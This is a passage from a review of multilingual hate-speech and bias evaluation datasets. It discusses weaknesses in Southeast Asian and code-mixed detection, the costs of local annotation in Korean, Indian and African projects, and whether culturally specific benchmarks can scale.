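*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, 2026) tested hate-speech detection in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Sentences with slang were the hardest. Models also had trouble with indirect hate and with posts that argue against hate. The last weakness could harm the groups a filter is meant to protect, because the filter may remove posts that quote an insult in order to object to it.

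Mixed-language text remains almost untested for fairness. The additional tests in HateCheckHIn show that models handle Hindi mixed with other languages badly, but not whether this harms some groups of users more than others. The African tweets could help answer that question, since many of them mix English with a local language, and the Moroccan tweets use both Arabic and Latin letters. An evaluator could mark which harmless posts are mixed and check whether a filter flags them more often than other harmless posts. To test demographic fairness, the evaluator would also need to know who writes mixed posts.

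### Can local datasets scale?

Ramesh and colleagues doubt that datasets can ever cover every language and culture. They point out that dialects and social groups differ within a single language, that many countries have people from all over the world, and that languages keep changing. They also advise against directly translating datasets when fairness is critical.

Talat and colleagues (2022), in *You Reap What You Sow*, argue instead that developers should build systems for particular cultural contexts and use models only in the languages they were trained for. Ramesh and colleagues consider this impractical because people from many backgrounds already use the same systems. Gamboa and colleagues, like Talat's group, favour local work. They cite a study in which women in rural India attended workshops and contributed sentences that reflect Hindi ideas about gender.

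The cost of local work depends on what the test has to measure:

| Project | People and work involved |
|---|---|
| Templates in six Indian languages | Five people thanked for evaluating and improving 14 machine-translated templates |
| Korean questions | Four native speakers among the researchers, a professional translator, and 100 survey answers for each of 290 stereotypes |
| Hate speech in 15 African languages | 27 authors, 78 annotators and a native speaker in charge of each language |

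The Korean survey alone required about 29,000 answers, not counting a separate check of whether people understood the questions. The African project paid its annotators more than the minimum wage and had support from the Lacuna Fund, which the Rockefeller Foundation, Google's charity and a Canadian government agency set up. An audit can be much cheaper when the test sentences already exist, as they did for Das and colleagues, who trained eight of the Bengali tools on a laptop.

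These costs make complete coverage unrealistic, but they are a weak argument against covering the largest languages. The three best-resourced classes in Joshi and colleagues' classification contain only 53 languages but about 5.2 billion of the 7.5 billion speakers counted. But the remaining speakers are the least likely to have any other protection, and a single dataset for a large language will not represent everyone who speaks it. A Bengali dataset needs different groups and vocabulary for Bangladesh and India, as a Spanish one does for Mexico and Spain.

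A practical design would combine a small set of items shared across languages with a local supplement, as the Korean test already does. Its 107 templates with the original groups allow comparisons with English, and its 119 new ones cover prejudices that a translation would miss. For a hate-speech filter, the local part should include real posts, because the people who write them choose their own targets and slang.

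Researchers still have to decide whose judgment counts as local. Jin and colleagues surveyed the general public and dropped stereotypes that too few respondents recognised, which cut the templates about sexual orientation from 25 to 12. They interpret this as a sign that Koreans have a narrower range of stereotypes about sexual orientation, but most respondents may never have noticed prejudices that gay Koreans meet regularly. A separate survey of gay Koreans would show which explanation is right.
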